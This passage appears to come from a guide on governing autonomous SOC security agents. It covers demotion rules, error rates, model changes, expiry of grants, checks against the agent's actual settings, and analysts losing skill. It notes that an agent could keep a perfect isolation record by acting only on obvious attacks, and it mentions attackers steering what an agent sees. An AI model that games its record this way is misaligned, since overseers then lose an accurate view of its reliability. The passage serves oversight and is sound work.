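A record of accurate isolations also leaves out the attacks that the agent missed. People complain when an agent disconnects a healthy laptop, but an unnoticed intrusion prompts no complaints. An agent could therefore keep a perfect isolation record by acting only on the most obvious attacks. Detecting this requires estimating recall, the share of real attacks that the agent caught, which only 25% of practitioners in Bromiley's survey tracked. A SOC can estimate recall by staging harmless attacks and rechecking a sample of the alerts that the agent dismissed.

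### Why two mistakes a quarter is a poor trigger

The sample row returns isolation to L2 after two false isolations in a quarter, whether the agent carried out ten isolations in that time (a 20% error rate) or a thousand (0.2%).

A rule that demotes an agent for making two or more mistakes in a quarter, and treats a quarter with none as grounds for promotion, can favour a less accurate agent because it acts less often. An agent that isolates 400 machines a quarter and is wrong 1% of the time has a 91% chance of being demoted. One that isolates five machines and is wrong 10% of the time has an 8% chance of being demoted and a 59% chance of qualifying for promotion.

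Counting mistakes is still useful because each wrong isolation harms the business, however many correct ones the agent made. A team could use the count to limit total harm and the error rate to judge reliability. The row would then list the number of mistakes that triggers a review, the minimum number of incidents before promotion, and the highest error rate the accountable person will accept. A single severe mistake, such as isolating a server without approval, should reduce the agent's authority immediately, whatever the count or error rate.

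### What past success can't predict

The arithmetic assumes that future cases resemble past ones, and this assumption fails first for rare events. If a certain kind of emergency occurs in one of every 500 incidents, an agent has about a 55% chance of handling 300 incidents without encountering it. Its clean record would then contain no evidence of how it handles that emergency.

Attackers can deliberately make an agent fail by choosing what it sees. Adversarial testing provides better evidence about this risk than another three months of handling routine alerts.

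An agent's track record no longer supports its authority once its model is replaced, because the record describes the old model's performance. The comparison with trainee doctors fails here, because a doctor remains the same person throughout. The Security Autonomy Matrix therefore treats a significant change of model or version as a reason to reconsider the agent's authority. A change to the agent's instructions or tools can alter its behaviour just as much, so it should also prompt a review.

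At forty isolations a quarter, an agent would need almost two years to complete 300, and its vendor would probably replace the model several times in that time. Most SOCs will therefore never prove a very low error rate from live isolations alone. They can also test each new model on their own closed cases before it goes live, which takes hours instead of years. These replays can reveal old cases that the new model gets wrong, but they don't reproduce an attacker who reacts to the defence. After a successful replay and a short supervised period, a team might restore the agent's authority over laptops but keep the cap, which works even if the replay missed something.

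### Demotion and expiry

An agent's authority should be harder to raise than to lower. In the Security Autonomy Matrix, only the accountable person may give an agent more autonomy, however good its record is. Speed matters more for demotion, so any analyst on duty should be able to return a grant to L2 and explain afterwards. A mistaken demotion would slow containment for a few hours, but an agent that nobody could demote might repeat an error all night. In the Agentic Trust Framework, a significant incident demotes a Principal automatically.

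Reversing an agent's action doesn't replace demoting the agent. When the help desk reconnects a wrongly isolated laptop, the employee can work again, but the agent still has the authority to isolate another laptop.

The circumstances behind a grant of authority can change without anyone noticing. The person who approved it may leave, or a harmless test server may start to handle payments. An expiry date means somebody has to review the grant anyway. In the Security Autonomy Matrix, all the grants in a row expire together, and any above L2 drop to L2 until the accountable person renews them. The default period can match an existing cycle, such as the annual policy review, with shorter periods for riskier work.

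An agent with an expired row would need approval even to read, including for each log search. The inconvenience is meant to push the accountable person to act. In a busy SOC, however, it could fill the approval queue within minutes, which would help an intruder if the row expired on a Saturday night. The company should set expiry for a weekday morning, send warnings weeks ahead, and let the on-call lead extend a grant for a few days during an attack. It should log each extension and allow only one, or extensions will become the normal way to renew.

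### When the record stops matching practice

A company's table of an agent's authority may not match what the agent does. Overdue renewals are the easiest sign to spot. If a row expired in June and the agent still isolates laptops by itself in September, the software never enforced the expiry. If the agent did drop to L2, analysts have spent three months approving actions that nobody intended to need approval.

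Renewals of an agent's authority without evidence are harder to notice, because the dates are in order. At each renewal, the accountable person should record how many incidents the agent handled, how many mistakes people found, how they looked for them and which model was running. "No problems reported" isn't enough, since it would also be true if nobody had checked.

The most dangerous sign is a setting that differs from the grant. The matrix may require an analyst to approve each deletion, while the mail system lets the agent delete without approval because an engineer widened its access during an outage and forgot to change it back. The matrix's owner can check a sample of rows against the settings, but where products allow it, a program can compare all of them every night. The company should also measure how long a demotion takes, from the mistake to the decision and from the decision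 to the changed setting. If the SOC manager demotes an agent on Monday but the engineer doesn't change the setting until Friday, the agent keeps its old authority until then.

An incident that follows from a grant deserves a separate review. If the accountable person knowingly accepted the risk of that harm, the question is whether to accept it again. If the grant's row never mentioned the harm, the company has to correct the row as well as the agent.

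Another sign is that staff don't know the rules exist. In Bromiley's survey, 50% of security leaders reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. Only 57 leaders took part, and they didn't necessarily work for the same organisations as the practitioners, so some of the gap may be chance. A company can check this by asking a night-shift analyst what the agent may do without approval and comparing the answer with the table.

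### Loss of skill

Demoting an agent works only if people can take its work back. If an agent has isolated laptops without approval for two years, the analysts who must now approve each isolation may have had little recent practice, and the newest may never have done the job. *AI in Security Operations*, a draft design guide (Aurelius and Vitruvius, 2026), describes the gradual decline of analysts' abilities as the hardest long-term risk to measure. A respondent in Bromiley's survey feared that a team that stops using its skills won't be able to cope when the AI fails. Crowley warns of AI output that "no one has the expertise to challenge".

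These are informed worries, not measurements of skill loss in SOCs. Some direct evidence comes from medicine, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. Finding growths on a screen is also a narrower skill than investigating an intrusion. Still, the result suggests that even experts can lose an ability within months.

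Using agents may keep junior analysts from acquiring skills in the first place. Tier 1 triage is tedious, but many analysts learn from it what normal activity looks like on their network. A SOC that gives all of this work to an agent may save money now but have nobody ready to promote to tier 2 in three years.

Agents could also help staff develop. Crowley found that meaningful work and career progression were the strongest reasons for SOC staff to stay, ahead of pay. Juniors may learn faster if an agent handles the repetitive alerts and they spend the time saved on real investigations with a senior colleague. That depends on managers using those hours for training instead of cutting jobs.

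To find out whether its analysts are losing skill, a SOC could give them a comparable set of closed cases to solve without AI every six months and track their accuracy and speed. It could also run some shifts with the agent in shadow mode while people do the triage, which would keep them in practice and provide fresh evidence for the agent's next renewal. If the analysts' results decline, the accountable person should treat that as a reason to narrow the agent's authority, even if the agent has made no mistakes.
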